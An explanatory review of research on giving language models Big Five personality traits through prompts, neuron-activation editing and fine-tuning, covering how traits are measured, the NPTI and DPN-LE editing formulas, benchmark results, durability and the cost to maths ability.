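# Giving language models chosen personality traits by neuron editing and fine-tuning, and how durable the traits are

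## What a personality trait is in a language model, and where it can be changed

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text one small piece at a time. Researchers can push a single model toward different manners, such as sociable, anxious or hostile, by giving it an instruction, by changing its internal activity while it runs, or by training it further. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained one model on Facebook posts by people with known personality scores, then used it to influence a second model's choice of words. In one example, a character called Sharif has helped a friend, Karis, out of a tight spot and asks how Karis is feeling. When the researchers push this second model toward extraversion, Karis answers, "Let's celebrate with a drink or something. I owe you one!" When they push it toward introversion, Karis answers the same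 question gratefully but sounds drained: "I think I'll just go back to my room and rest for a bit."

In this field, a trait is a tendency in how a model responds that shows across many questions, so one reply cannot establish it. Li and colleagues also generated an answer from a Karis low in conscientiousness, and that Karis proposes a drink too. A reader who saw only that line might well attribute it to extraversion. Across the whole dataset, though, the high-extraversion answers average about 57 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the low-extraversion answers 51, which fits the talkativeness that psychologists find in extraverted people.

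Saying that a model has a trait does not imply that it has inner experience. A model that scores high on neuroticism writes anxious text, but none of the measurements described below can show whether anything feels anxious. In *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, one of the first studies of the subject, Caron and Srivastava (2022) study how a reader would perceive the personality in a model's text, and state that they do not assume models resemble people. A persona is the whole character that a model presents, made up of many traits.

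Language models have personality-like tendencies before anyone tries to give them any. Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022), in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, compared text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with a sample of the kind of web pages OpenAI had trained it on. When GPT-2 wrote freely, its trait scores had almost the same distribution as those of the web pages, with a distance of at most about 0.10 for any trait. When they prompted it with statements from a personality questionnaire, the distance for extraversion rose from 0.05 to 0.63, so the questionnaire, as part of the context, changed the trait it was supposed to measure.

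### The Big Five and how researchers measure them

Nearly all of this work takes its traits from the Big Five, the most widely used classification in personality psychology. Each trait runs from low to high, and psychologists divide each into six narrower facets. The facets below are those used in *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (Deng, Tang and colleagues, 2024).

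| Trait | High end | Low end | Facets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious, inventive | cautious, conventional | imagination, artistic interests, emotionality, adventurousness, intellect, liberalism |
| Conscientiousness | organised, reliable | careless, impulsive | self-efficacy, orderliness, dutifulness, achievement-striving, self-discipline, cautiousness |
| Extraversion | outgoing, energetic | reserved, solitary | friendliness, gregariousness, assertiveness, activity level, excitement-seeking, cheerfulness |
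| Agreeableness | kind, cooperative | hostile, distrustful | trust, morality, altruism, cooperation, modesty, sympathy |
| Neuroticism | anxious, easily upset | calm, secure | anxiety, anger, depression, self-consciousness, immoderation, vulnerability |

Some studies report emotional stability, which is neuroticism with the scale reversed. The classification suits language models fairly well because human traits affect how people write. Li and colleagues cite a study of bloggers in which extraverted people used more words like "friends" and "drinking", conscientious people used "completed" more and swore less, and neurotic people used more words for negative emotions.

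The oldest way to measure the traits is a questionnaire. A person reads a statement such as "I am the life of the party" and rates it from 1 to 5. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 such items, and the IPIP-NEO, a free alternative, comes in versions of 120 and 300. To test a model, the experimenter puts each item in the prompt and records the number the model gives. Li and colleagues did this five times because a model's answers vary from run to run. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, scored 3.0 or 3.1 on every BFI trait before they changed anything, which may reflect a very even temperament or a habit of picking the middle option. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 4.4 for openness on the BFI but 3.6 on the IPIP-NEO, a large gap on a five-point scale for two tests meant to measure the same trait.

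Many questionnaire items also make little sense for a language model because they concern human activities, such as going to parties. In addition, some researchers induce a trait with the same sentences they later use to test for it. *LMLPA* (2024) addresses the first problem by replacing the human activities with things a text model does. For example, an extraversion item concerns how far the model produces long responses, and a conscientiousness item concerns how thoroughly it checks them for factual errors.

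With open-ended questions, the model writes a free answer about a situation instead of using a rating scale, and a second language model, the LLM judge, scores the answer. Deng and colleagues built a set of such questions called PersonalityBench. One describes an influential stranger at a social event who could help the respondent's career, and asks whether the respondent would start a conversation. They preferred such dilemmas to small talk because opposite personalities can give much the same answer to a question about weekend habits. Their judge, ChatGPT, reads the question and the answer, writes an explanation of at most thirty words, and rates the trait from 1 to 5. A separate prompt has it rate fluency on the same scale, which is useful because a strong enough push toward a trait can make the writing much less fluent.

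A judge's score still depends on the experimenter's wording. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a check for this. The experimenter rewords the questions or adds a single line of role framing, and keeps the model, the number of questions and the judging procedure fixed, so any change in the score comes from the wording.

The remaining method is to have the model choose between two traits, or among several answers that express different traits, and count its choices over many rounds. This ranks the traits by preference, whereas a questionnaire scores each one separately. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (Cho and Cheong, 2025) describes a benchmark with a related format, TRAIT, which has more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions. Its makers derived them from the BFI and from a short test for narcissism,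 Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

### Inside the model

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer uses it to compute an update that is added to the vector. Researchers call this continually updated vector the residual stream. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

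The feed-forward part is where the "neurons" in this literature sit. Deng and colleagues write it, for models such as LLaMA, as

$$h = \left(\sigma(\hat{h}W_1)\odot(\hat{h}W_3)\right)W_2$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the attention part's output vector, $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ are learned matrices, $\sigma$ is a function that pushes strongly negative values toward zero, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each neuron is one entry of $\sigma(\hat{h}W_1)$. Its column of $W_1$ determines what it responds to, and its row of $W_2$ determines what it contributes to the residual stream when it is active. Each neuron has a fixed position, so an experimenter can track the activity of, for example, the 12,975th neuron of the 15th layer from one token to the next.

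The neuron's activation is its value at a given token. Activations depend on the text and disappear when the run ends. The matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same in every conversation.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies prompts with example responses and adjusts the weights to make each token of those responses more likely. If the examples are all cheerful, cheerful wording becomes more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model. Such pairs are easy to make for a trait. Li and colleagues used a high-openness reply as the preferred response and a low-openness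 reply to the same remark as the rejected one.

Both kinds of training can use LoRA, which stores the change in far fewer numbers. LoRA leaves each original matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product the model adds to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while the two thin matrices hold 65,536 in total at rank 8, the setting Deng and colleagues used.

### Where a trait can enter, and how long it stays

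There are three places to put a trait: the prompt, the activations and the weights.

Changing the prompt requires no access to the model's internals, and Caron and Srivastava showed in 2022 that a single sentence in it can shift the measured traits of GPT-2 and BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. They turned a 50-item questionnaire into sentences with a gap, such as "I am {blank} the life of the party", which the models completed with an adverb from "never" to "always". Then they put one completed item in front of the questionnaire and measured how far the trait score moved. The observed shifts correlated with the expected shifts at 0.40 for BERT and 0.54 for GPT-2. Some of this could come from a model copying the adverb when it reached the same item in the questionnaire. When Caron and Srivastava replaced the answer to that item with the model's original one, the correlations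 fell to 0.25 and 0.40, so copying may account for some of the effect, but much of it remains.

Longer contexts worked too. When the contexts were volunteers' descriptions of themselves, the models' scores correlated with the volunteers' own questionnaire results at up to 0.48.

Prompts have since become more precise. Cho and Cheong specify the level of a trait as a number in the prompt, along with a definition of the trait and a description of typical behaviour. They raised one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of ten, held the other four at 50, and gave the model a questionnaire at each step. Most of the correlations between the assigned number and the questionnaire score were above 0.85. For openness in LLaMA3-8B, the correlation was 0.49 with a brief description of the trait and 0.82 with a more detailed one.

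A trait set by a prompt lasts as long as the prompt stays in the context, the text that the model reads before each reply. Cho and Cheong's simulated speakers keep the personality prompt as the first entry in their memory, so the model reads it again at every turn. If software drops the prompt to make room in a long conversation, the model no longer has the instruction.

An activation edit uses extra code to change selected values inside the model as it processes each token. Deng and colleagues change the values of individual neurons. Activation Addition, a 2023 method they used for comparison, shifts the residual stream at a single layer in a direction called a steering vector. Neither method changes the weights, so switching off the code restores the original model exactly. However, replies written under the edit remain in the conversation, and since context alone can shift a trait score,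 some of the trait may persist.

A change to the weights persists across conversations until someone changes the weights again. With LoRA, removing the added matrices undoes the change. In early work using this approach, Karra and colleagues started with written answers to open-ended questions about how to act in a given situation. Each answer had Big Five scores attached. They selected the answers relevant to one trait and fine-tuned a model on them. In a variant, they trained the model to distinguish the high end of a trait from the low end, then used the altered weights to generate text. They planned to measure the effect by prompting the model with questionnaire statements and running a classifier on its free-text replies. They warned that plain fine-tuning gives little control over exactly where a trait ends up.

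A trait trained into a model's weights may still appear only when the prompt calls for it. Li and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models with instructions that named the trait and its level, as the training data had, so the training had strengthened the response to a cue. Deng and colleagues used a fine-tuned model as a comparison and tested it with a prompt that contained no personality words, so any trait that appeared had to come from the weights. Both set-ups are called fine-tuning for personality, but they support different claims about how lasting the result is.

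### Four questions about durability

A trait lasts at most as long as the change that induces it, and it can fade sooner. A model's replies can drift away from a prompt that is still in the context, and a user can talk a model out of character while its altered weights stay in place. Durability is the extent to which an induced trait survives such pressures, and assessing it involves four questions that need separate evidence.

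A trait's durability can be tested in four ways. The first is to check whether the trait score matches behaviour. A model may rate itself as highly agreeable on a questionnaire but be no more cooperative on a task, in which case the trait has not carried over to even the first change of setting. The second is to instruct the model to drop the trait. This is a hard test for a trait that came from an instruction, but a fair one for a trait that someone claims to have trained in. The third is to see whether the trait lasts through long conversations and new contexts, where the model's earlier replies and the user's manner become competing influences. The fourth is to see whether it survives further training. Developers fine-tune models repeatedly, often for reasons unrelated to personality, and each round can change the same weights that carry the trait.

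## Finding personality neurons and changing their activity

To give a model a trait by changing its neurons' activity, an experimenter first has to decide which neurons to change. LLaMA-3-8B has 14,336 feed-forward neurons in each of its 32 layers, nearly 460,000 in all, and it isn't obvious which ones affect extraversion. In neuron-based personality trait induction (NPTI), which Deng and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, the model answers questions as two opposite characters, and the researchers look for neurons that are active more often for one character than for the other. Then they remove the character descriptions and raise or lower those neurons' activity while the model answers new questions. Later papers on editing personality neurons use NPTI as a baseline.

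### The questions behind the search

The comparison requires many answers in which opposite personalities would differ. PersonalityBench provides 180,000 items, 36,000 for each trait. Each item pairs a personality description with a question about a situation.

Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT write the descriptions by expanding the adjectives and facets of each trait into a few second-person sentences, such as "You are an extraverted person who thrives in social settings." They corrected the first ten descriptions by hand, one for each end of each trait, and gave them to ChatGPT as examples for writing many more.

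Deng and colleagues based the questions on the concrete behaviours that the 300-item IPIP-NEO lists for every facet. They paired a behaviour, such as making friends easily, with an everyday topic, such as travel, and had ChatGPT write a scenario around the two that contained a dilemma or a conflict of priorities. They told ChatGPT to write at least 100 words, ask only what the respondent would feel or do, and avoid emotional words like "enthusiastic". In a second pass, ChatGPT looked for weaknesses in the questions and rewrote them. In one example, the respondent chooses between joining a group fitness class and exercising alone at home.

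The rewriting matters because a scenario can easily give the answer away. In one bad example from the guidelines for the human checkers, the respondent "opened up quickly" about films and is asked how that felt, but opening up quickly already suggests extraversion. Five students checked a sample of 400 questions. A majority of them agreed that between 90% and 99% of the questions, depending on the trait, could separate opposite personalities. Extraversion had the lowest rate.

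Deng and colleagues built a separate test set of about 90 questions per trait from SocialIQA, a dataset about everyday social situations, so the model is not tested on the questions used to find its neurons. But ChatGPT wrote the descriptions and the search questions and also scored the final answers, so the trait in these experiments is largely ChatGPT's idea of it.

### Which neurons count as personality neurons

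Suppose the trait is extraversion. The model answers the search questions with descriptions of extraverted people in its prompt, and again with descriptions of introverted people. For every neuron $i$, the experimenter counts the generated tokens on which its activation is above zero and divides by the total number of tokens $n$:

$$\Pr\nolimits_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\left(\sigma(\hat{h}_jW_1)_i>0\right)$$

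The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ stands for 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. The difference between the two characters is then

$$\delta_i=\Pr\nolimits_i^{+}-\Pr\nolimits_i^{-}$$

A neuron with $\delta$ above 0.10 counts as an extraversion neuron, and one with $\delta$ below −0.10 counts as an introversion neuron. The method does not change the other neurons. It does not account for how strongly a neuron activates, so an activation of 0.01 counts as much as an activation of 3.

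The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of answers have in common. A neuron that responds to commas, or to talk of gyms, will be active about equally often in both. But the subtraction does not remove every difference unrelated to personality. The extraverted answer about the fitness class begins "I'm all about that group fitness vibe!", and a neuron that responds to exclamation marks or slang could well pass the threshold. So $\delta$ only measures how a neuron's activity correlates with the trait. Editing the neurons tests whether they cause the trait, but because the edit changes thousands at once, it tests them as a set and gives little evidence about any single neuron.

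The sets of neurons linked to each trait are large. *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies 10,278 neurons for high conscientiousness in LLaMA-3-8B and 16,997 for low, and 28,193 for high openness and 31,790 for low. An edit raises the activity of one set and suppresses the other, so steering openness in either direction can affect about 60,000 neurons, or 13% of the total. With so many neurons involved, the term "personality neuron" probably overstates how specialized they are.

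The activity of some neurons does track the trait they are assigned to. Deng and colleagues recorded the activation of the 12,975th neuron of the 15th layer, which belongs to the agreeable set, on every token of the model's answers. Most of the values were above zero when the model played an agreeable person and slightly below zero when it played a disagreeable one. They compare this neuron with one that researchers found in 2017 in an older type of network, where the sign of the neuron's activation followed the sentiment of the text.

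### The edit

While the model writes, the code replaces each neuron's original value $n_{\text{ori}}$ with a new value $n$:

$$n=\begin{cases}\min(0,\,n_{\text{ori}}) & \text{for neurons of the opposite pole}\\[2pt] n_{\text{ori}}+\gamma\cdot a_{95}\cdot f(\delta) & \text{for neurons of the wanted pole}\\[2pt] n_{\text{ori}} & \text{for all others}\end{cases}$$

$$f(\delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(|\delta|-0.15)}}$$

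To make a model extraverted, the code holds the introversion neurons at or below zero and raises the extraversion neurons. To make it introverted, the code does the reverse. The overall strength is set by $\gamma$, which Deng and colleagues set to 1.4 for LLaMA-3-8B. The term $a_{95}$ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's activation, so neurons that normally take large values are raised more. The weight $f(\delta)$ is larger for neurons that better separate the two characters. It is 0.38 for a neuron at the threshold, 0.5 at $\delta$ = 0.15 and 0.92 at $\delta$ = 0.40.

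Here is an example with invented numbers. A neuron is active on 62% of the tokens in extraverted answers and 41% of the tokens in introverted ones, so $\delta$ = 0.21 and $f$ is about 0.646. If its $a_{95}$ is 0.8, the edit adds 1.4 × 0.8 × 0.646, or about 0.72, to its activation on every token. An activation of −0.05 becomes 0.67, and one of 0.30 becomes 1.02. For a neuron with the same $a_{95}$ but a $\delta$ of 0.11, the edit adds about 0.45. For an introversion neuron, an activation of 0.30 becomes zero, and one of −0.05 doesn't change.

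The factor $a_{95}$ scales the change to each neuron's usual range but does not cap the result, so Deng and colleagues slightly overstate its effect when they write that it makes the change respect each neuron's upper bounds. With $\gamma$ at 1.4, for any neuron with $\delta$ above about 0.24, the change adds more than the neuron's own 95th percentile to its existing value on every token.

The gain is constant, but its effect on the text also varies from token to token because the layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching entry of $\hat{h}W_3$. The same 0.72 may have a large effect at one token and almost none at the next.

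Finding and editing the neurons takes little compute. On a single graphics processor, the search took 0.11 seconds per question, or a little over an hour for one trait's 36,000 questions. Fine-tuning took 0.26 seconds per question. Answering a test question took 0.09 seconds with the edit and 0.08 seconds with a simple prompt.

### How strongly the trait shows

The test prompt contains no personality words, but it asks the edited model to imagine being a real person rather than a language model and to answer from authentic thoughts and emotions. The prompt therefore helps the edit overcome the model's usual polite assistant manner. *Personality Vector* (2025), which uses NPTI as a baseline on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, keeps the same framing.

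Deng and colleagues compare NPTI with two kinds of prompt. The simple prompt contains a single adjective, such as "neurotic" or "calm", and the detailed prompt contains a description of the trait written by ChatGPT. They use their fine-tuned model as an approximate upper limit.

When the target is the low end of a trait, the experimenter subtracts the judge's 1-to-5 rating from 6, as *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains. The experimenter then adds the averages for the high and low ends, so the maximum score is 10. A method with no effect scores about 6, so the useful part of the scale runs from 6 to 10. For example, a model rated 3.5 whatever the target gets 3.5 for the high end and 2.5 for the low end. When Zheng and colleagues ran their own editing method on Qwen2.5-7B with the editing strength set to zero, the average was 5.99.

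These are the LLaMA-3-8B scores, with the variance across answers in brackets:

| Trait | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | NPTI | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9.72 (0.34) | 9.68 (0.42) | 9.64 (0.49) | 9.87 (0.25) |
| Conscientiousness | 9.24 (1.06) | 9.24 (1.18) | 9.25 (0.66) | 9.23 (0.85) |
| Extraversion | 9.50 (1.02) | 9.46 (0.68) | 9.86 (0.14) | 9.86 (0.15) |
| Neuroticism | 7.18 (1.22) | 9.54 (0.66) | 9.92 (0.07) | 9.42 (0.75) |
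| Openness | 6.31 (1.14) | 9.21 (1.19) | 8.50 (1.08) | 9.66 (0.44) |
| Average | 8.39 (0.96) | 9.43 (0.83) | 9.43 (0.49) | 9.61 (0.49) |

The simple prompt does badly only on neuroticism and openness. It scores 6.31 on openness, which means the words "open" and "closed" have almost no effect. NPTI is no stronger on average than the detailed prompt. It scores clearly higher on extraversion and neuroticism but clearly lower on openness. Activation Addition, the steering-vector method, averaged 8.20, and a method that edits attention heads reached only 6.93.

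NPTI does give more consistent scores than the detailed prompt, with a variance of 0.49 against 0.83. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since scores that average 9.92 out of 10 have little room to vary. Conscientiousness is the fairer comparison because the two methods have practically the same average there, and NPTI still cuts the variance from 1.18 to 0.66. For agreeableness, though, NPTI's variance is slightly higher than the prompt's. The variance is measured across separate questions, each with one answer, so a low value means that the trait shows about equally in many situations. It doesn't measure whether the trait still shows by the tenth reply in a conversation.

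Human judges gave similar results. Five of them ranked answers from five methods to 200 questions, with lower ranks better. NPTI averaged 2.27, the detailed prompt 2.32, fine-tuning 2.37 and the simple prompt 2.79. Any two judges ordered between 65% and 87% of the answer pairs the same way, so the 0.05 gap between NPTI and the detailed prompt is weak evidence that NPTI is better. Wei and colleagues later had five people rank four methods, including their own, and the detailed prompt ranked better than NPTI, at 2.42 against 2.62.

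Wei and colleagues also built a harder test, SPBench, with 90 questions per trait spread over 30 topics. NPTI scored 9.09 on it, with a variance of 0.66, and the detailed prompt scored 9.10, with a variance of 1.04. As in the LLaMA result, the two methods produced about equally strong traits, but NPTI's scores varied less.

### Other models

On other models NPTI often beats the detailed prompt by a wide margin, but part of that margin is due to the prompt's weakness. On Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the detailed prompt did worse on average than the single adjective. A user could try both and keep the better one, so the middle column below uses the better prompt for each trait and averages the five scores.

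| Model | Tested by | Detailed prompt | Better prompt for each trait | NPTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Deng and colleagues | 9.43 | 9.44 | 9.43 |
| Mistral-7B | Deng and colleagues | 7.41 | 8.16 | 8.22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Deng and colleagues | 8.86 | 9.07 | 9.15 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Wei and colleagues | 9.37 | 9.51 | 9.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Deng and colleagues | 8.27 | 8.99 | 9.47 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Wei and colleagues | 7.90 | 7.90 | 9.28 |
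| Qwen3-8B | Wei and colleagues | 9.35 | 9.37 | 9.83 |
| Qwen3-14B | Wei and colleagues | 9.27 | 9.37 | 9.81 |

The advantage in strength nearly disappears on LLaMA, Mistral and both Gemma models. The Qwen models are the exception, and the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, benefits most. It responds weakly to personality prompts, but the prompts still cause large enough differences in its neurons for the edit to amplify them into a strong trait. Editing therefore seems to have an advantage for small models that follow descriptions poorly.

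### Settings and layers

As Deng and colleagues increased $\gamma$, the strength of the edit, trait scores rose and fluency fell. They chose the value that gave the highest trait score without fluency falling below that of the prompts. Lowering the 10% threshold selects more neurons, which also raises trait scores and reduces fluency. When they removed the weight $f(\delta)$, trait scores hardly changed but fluency fell for most traits. This suggests that weakly related neurons add little to the trait and have other functions that the edit disrupts. With the chosen settings, fluency averages 9.86 out of 10, against 9.92 for the detailed prompt. The edited model also loses some of its ability on other tasks.

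Wei and colleagues tried strengths $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 1.5 and found that NPTI does worse than the detailed prompt at the low end. Its tie with the prompt on LLaMA-3-8B therefore depends on choosing $\gamma$ well.

Researchers have found personality neurons concentrated in different parts of the model. Deng and colleagues found most of them in the deeper layers, near the output. Wei and colleagues, who searched separately within each topic, found the highest concentration in the middle layers. Zheng and colleagues examined whole layers instead of counting neurons. In LLaMA-3-8B, they found that activations for opposite poles of a trait formed separate clusters from layer 12 onward, and that the gap widened in later layers.

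To find which layers matter most, Deng and colleagues edited the neurons for agreeableness and neuroticism one layer at a time, and then in groups of five consecutive layers. Editing the middle layers had the largest effect, even though later layers contain more of these neurons. A plausible reason is that every later layer builds on what a middle layer adds to the residual stream, while a change near the output passes through few further layers. No group of five layers worked as well as editing all the layers, so NPTI edits all of them.

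The set of neurons also changes with the question's topic. Wei and colleagues sorted the PersonalityBench questions into 30 topics and repeated the search for each. When they mapped the results, the most distant topics within one trait were about as far apart as different traits. NPTI's single list of neurons for extraversion is therefore an average over situations that may involve rather different neurons.

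The IRIS method keeps a separate list of neurons for each topic and weights the lists by how closely the new question resembles each topic. On LLaMA-3-8B, this raises the PersonalityBench average from 9.43 to 9.59 and lowers the variance from 0.49 to 0.30. The topic still affects the result, and neuroticism came out much weaker than usual on questions about history and nostalgia.

### Two traits at once

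Each trait has its own list of neurons, so an experimenter can edit for two traits at once. Deng and colleagues did this for extraversion and neuroticism, then asked the model the question about the influential stranger. Its answer described the chance as "a golden ticket" and then included the worry "What if I say something stupid".

Deng and colleagues say that when a simple prompt names both extraversion and neuroticism, the model shows only the extraversion. Their example hardly supports this, since the prompted model describes hyperventilating and having to calm itself down. A better example combines openness with low conscientiousness. When asked about a new adventure that clashes with a family trip, the prompted model keeps to the trip and the edited model cancels it.

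These are a few selected answers without scores, so they show that blending traits can work but not how often it does. The edit formula also covers only one trait at a time, so it does not specify how to edit a neuron that belongs to the wanted pole of one trait and the unwanted pole of the other.

### What the tests leave out

Deng and colleagues measured NPTI's trait scores only in exchanges of one question and one answer. Even in the appendices, they report no conversations of several turns and no tests in which they told an edited model to drop its trait or adopt the opposite one. The edit acts on every token, so unlike a prompt it cannot fall out of the context, but that does not guarantee that the trait will persist under pressure.

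Edited models still followed most instructions in a standard instruction-following benchmark, so a plain request to stop sounding anxious might well have some effect. But Wei and colleagues report that steering a model toward low openness can make it refuse to engage with the question.

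## What neuron edits cost, and whether fewer neurons suffice

An NPTI edit acts on every token, so any damage it does to the model's other abilities lasts as long as the trait does. Two teams measured this damage on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, both with the editing strength $\gamma$ at 1.4. Deng and colleagues found mostly slight declines, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy on maths problems fell by an average of 16.0 percentage points when they edited the model toward the high end of a trait and 40.8 points when toward the low end.

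### The same edit in two tests

Both teams used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The unedited model solved 77.9% of them in Deng and colleagues' test and 75.4% in Zheng and colleagues'. The table gives the change after each edit, in percentage points.

| Trait | High end, Deng | High end, Zheng | Low end, Deng | Low end, Zheng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −1.1 | −15.1 | −3.2 | −33.2 |
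| Conscientiousness | +0.3 | −5.2 | −1.9 | −29.3 |
| Extraversion | −1.2 | −14.6 | −3.4 | −60.3 |
| Neuroticism | −2.4 | −27.6 | −0.5 | −15.1 |
| Openness | −0.8 | −17.6 | −4.1 | −66.0 |
| Average | −1.0 | −16.0 | −2.6 | −40.8 |

With the edit for low openness, the model solved 73.8% of the problems in one test and about 9% in the other.

The two sets of results rank the ten edits similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. In both, low openness does the most damage, followed by low extraversion and low agreeableness, and high conscientiousness does the least. But Zheng and colleagues' average losses are roughly fifteen times as large, for both the high and low ends of the traits. This seems to be the same effect, showing up much more strongly under their test conditions.

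The prompt is a likely reason. Deng and colleagues used Meta's published settings for GSM8K, which place eight worked examples before each problem. Zheng and colleagues do not state their prompt format. If they included no examples, the unedited model could still have done about as well, which would fit the similar starting scores. But an edited model with no examples to imitate would be freer to answer in character, and a model playing a character low in openness may refuse to engage at all. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, and so can a correct solution in a form the scoring program doesn't recognise. Neither team reports how many of the lost answers contained bad arithmetic and how many contained none. Zheng and colleagues may also have implemented the edit slightly differently.

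Results on two other benchmarks make a generally broken model unlikely. TriviaQA asks for facts, and HotpotQA asks questions that require combining several facts. On TriviaQA, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 66.4% by 5.1 points for high-end edits and 6.5 for low-end edits. On HotpotQA, it started at only 13.0%, then rose by 0.5 points for high-end edits and fell by 1.5 for low-end edits. Answers on these tests take a few words, while a GSM8K solution takes several sentences, which gives the edit far more chances to cause a slip that can spoil the result.

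The TriviaQA figures should be read with some caution. Zheng and colleagues also report F1, a score for partial word overlap, and the unedited model's F1 of 60.6 is lower than its exact-match score. That can't happen under the definitions they give, because an exactly correct answer has full overlap. They probably counted exact matches more loosely than they describe.

Deng and colleagues found some larger losses on other tests than on maths. High neuroticism lowered scores by 7.0 points on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and high extraversion lowered them by 5.4 points on an instruction-following benchmark. High conscientiousness slightly improved every score, which they attribute to more detailed explanations. On GSM8K the improvement was about four problems out of 1,319, so it could easily be chance.

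The choice of benchmark matters just as much for other ways of editing personality. In *PERSONA* (2026), which adds trait vectors to the activations, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, went from 0.71 to 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B and stayed at 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports only a marginal change on MMLU. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), which steers with features extracted by a separate network, describes the effect on performance as nearly negligible. These methods may do less damage than neuron editing, but a model can answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, so MMLU scores give little indication of whether it can still complete a long calculation.

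### Why a personality edit might disturb arithmetic

Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that neurons have several functions. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when those functions are unrelated. If a neuron that is more active in introverted answers also helps with arithmetic, holding it at or below zero will disturb both. NPTI selects about 21,000 neurons for each end of a trait, so it could easily include many such neurons.

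*LANCET* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that some neurons serve both of two abilities, getting facts right and staying faithful to a supplied text. Let $g_{\text{fact},k}$ and $g_{\text{faith},k}$ be the sensitivity of each ability to a change in neuron $k$. If each neuron served at most one ability, the product $g_{\text{fact},k}\cdot g_{\text{faith},k}$ would be zero for every neuron. But improving one ability often affects the other, so the product can't be zero everywhere. An edit that changes a shared neuron by $\Delta h_k$ will then disturb faithfulness by roughly $g_{\text{faith},k}\cdot\Delta h_k$. The argument shows that some neurons are shared if the abilities are linked, but not how many or how large the disturbance is.

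*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) examines how much concepts share neurons. Its "neurons" are single entries of the vector that a layer outputs, not the feed-forward neurons that NPTI edits. In GPT-2, the 30% of neurons that responded most strongly to positive film reviews overlapped by more than 60% with the 30% that responded most strongly to negative ones. Random groups of that size would overlap by about 30%. Much of this overlap may be because both kinds of text are film reviews. But switching off the neurons most important for one concept also made the model worse at others, whichever of three standard methods was used to choose the neurons.

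The main evidence that the selected neurons also serve other functions is the drop in ability. Zheng and colleagues' direct evidence is weaker. They plotted the model's activations under high-trait and low-trait descriptions and say that neurons in the area where the two groups overlap serve both personality and general knowledge. But each point in the plot is a sample of text, not a neuron, and the comparison included no general-knowledge questions.

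The personality the model takes on may also cause that drop. When Deng and colleagues read the answers of the model edited for high neuroticism, they found it anxious and unsure of its explanations, and they think this led it to wrong answers. A model that convincingly plays a closed-minded or withdrawn person might do badly at maths even if the edit left every arithmetic neuron alone. Prompting the unedited model to show the same trait at the same strength, then giving it the same maths problems, could separate the two causes, but neither team reports that test.

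The pattern across traits fits both explanations. Zheng and colleagues suggest that low-end edits do more harm because they work against the model's usual positive manner. Neuroticism is the exception in the table, with high-end edits doing more harm. This fits the idea too, since the model is usually calm. In both teams' results, for all five traits, edits toward the end farther from a helpful assistant do more harm.

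### A smaller edit

If the harm comes from editing more neurons than necessary, selecting them more strictly should reduce it. Zheng and colleagues designed a method with stricter selection, dual personality neuron localization and editing (DPN-LE), and published it in July 2026 in the Findings of the ACL, a language-technology conference.

DPN-LE gives the model each of the first 1,000 PersonalityBench questions for a trait twice, once with a description of a person high in the trait and once with a description of a person low in it. It records every feed-forward neuron's value at the last token of the prompt, whereas NPTI counts activity over all the tokens of the answers. The recorded value also differs slightly, because DPN-LE takes it after the layer has multiplied the activation by the matching entry of $\hat{h}W_3$.

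For each neuron, they compute the difference $s$ between its average value under the two kinds of description. They also compute Cohen's $d$, which expresses that difference relative to how much the neuron's value normally varies:

$$s=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-},\qquad d=\frac{\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{+}^{2}+\sigma_{-}^{2})/2}}$$

Here $\bar h^{+}$ and $\bar h^{-}$ are the averages for the high-trait and low-trait prompts, and $\sigma_{+}$ and $\sigma_{-}$ are the standard deviations. For example, if a neuron averages 0.50 (standard deviation 0.30) for the high-trait prompts and 0.20 (standard deviation 0.40) for the low-trait prompts, then $s$ is 0.30, the denominator is $\sqrt{(0.09+0.16)/2}$ or about 0.354, and $d$ is about 0.85.

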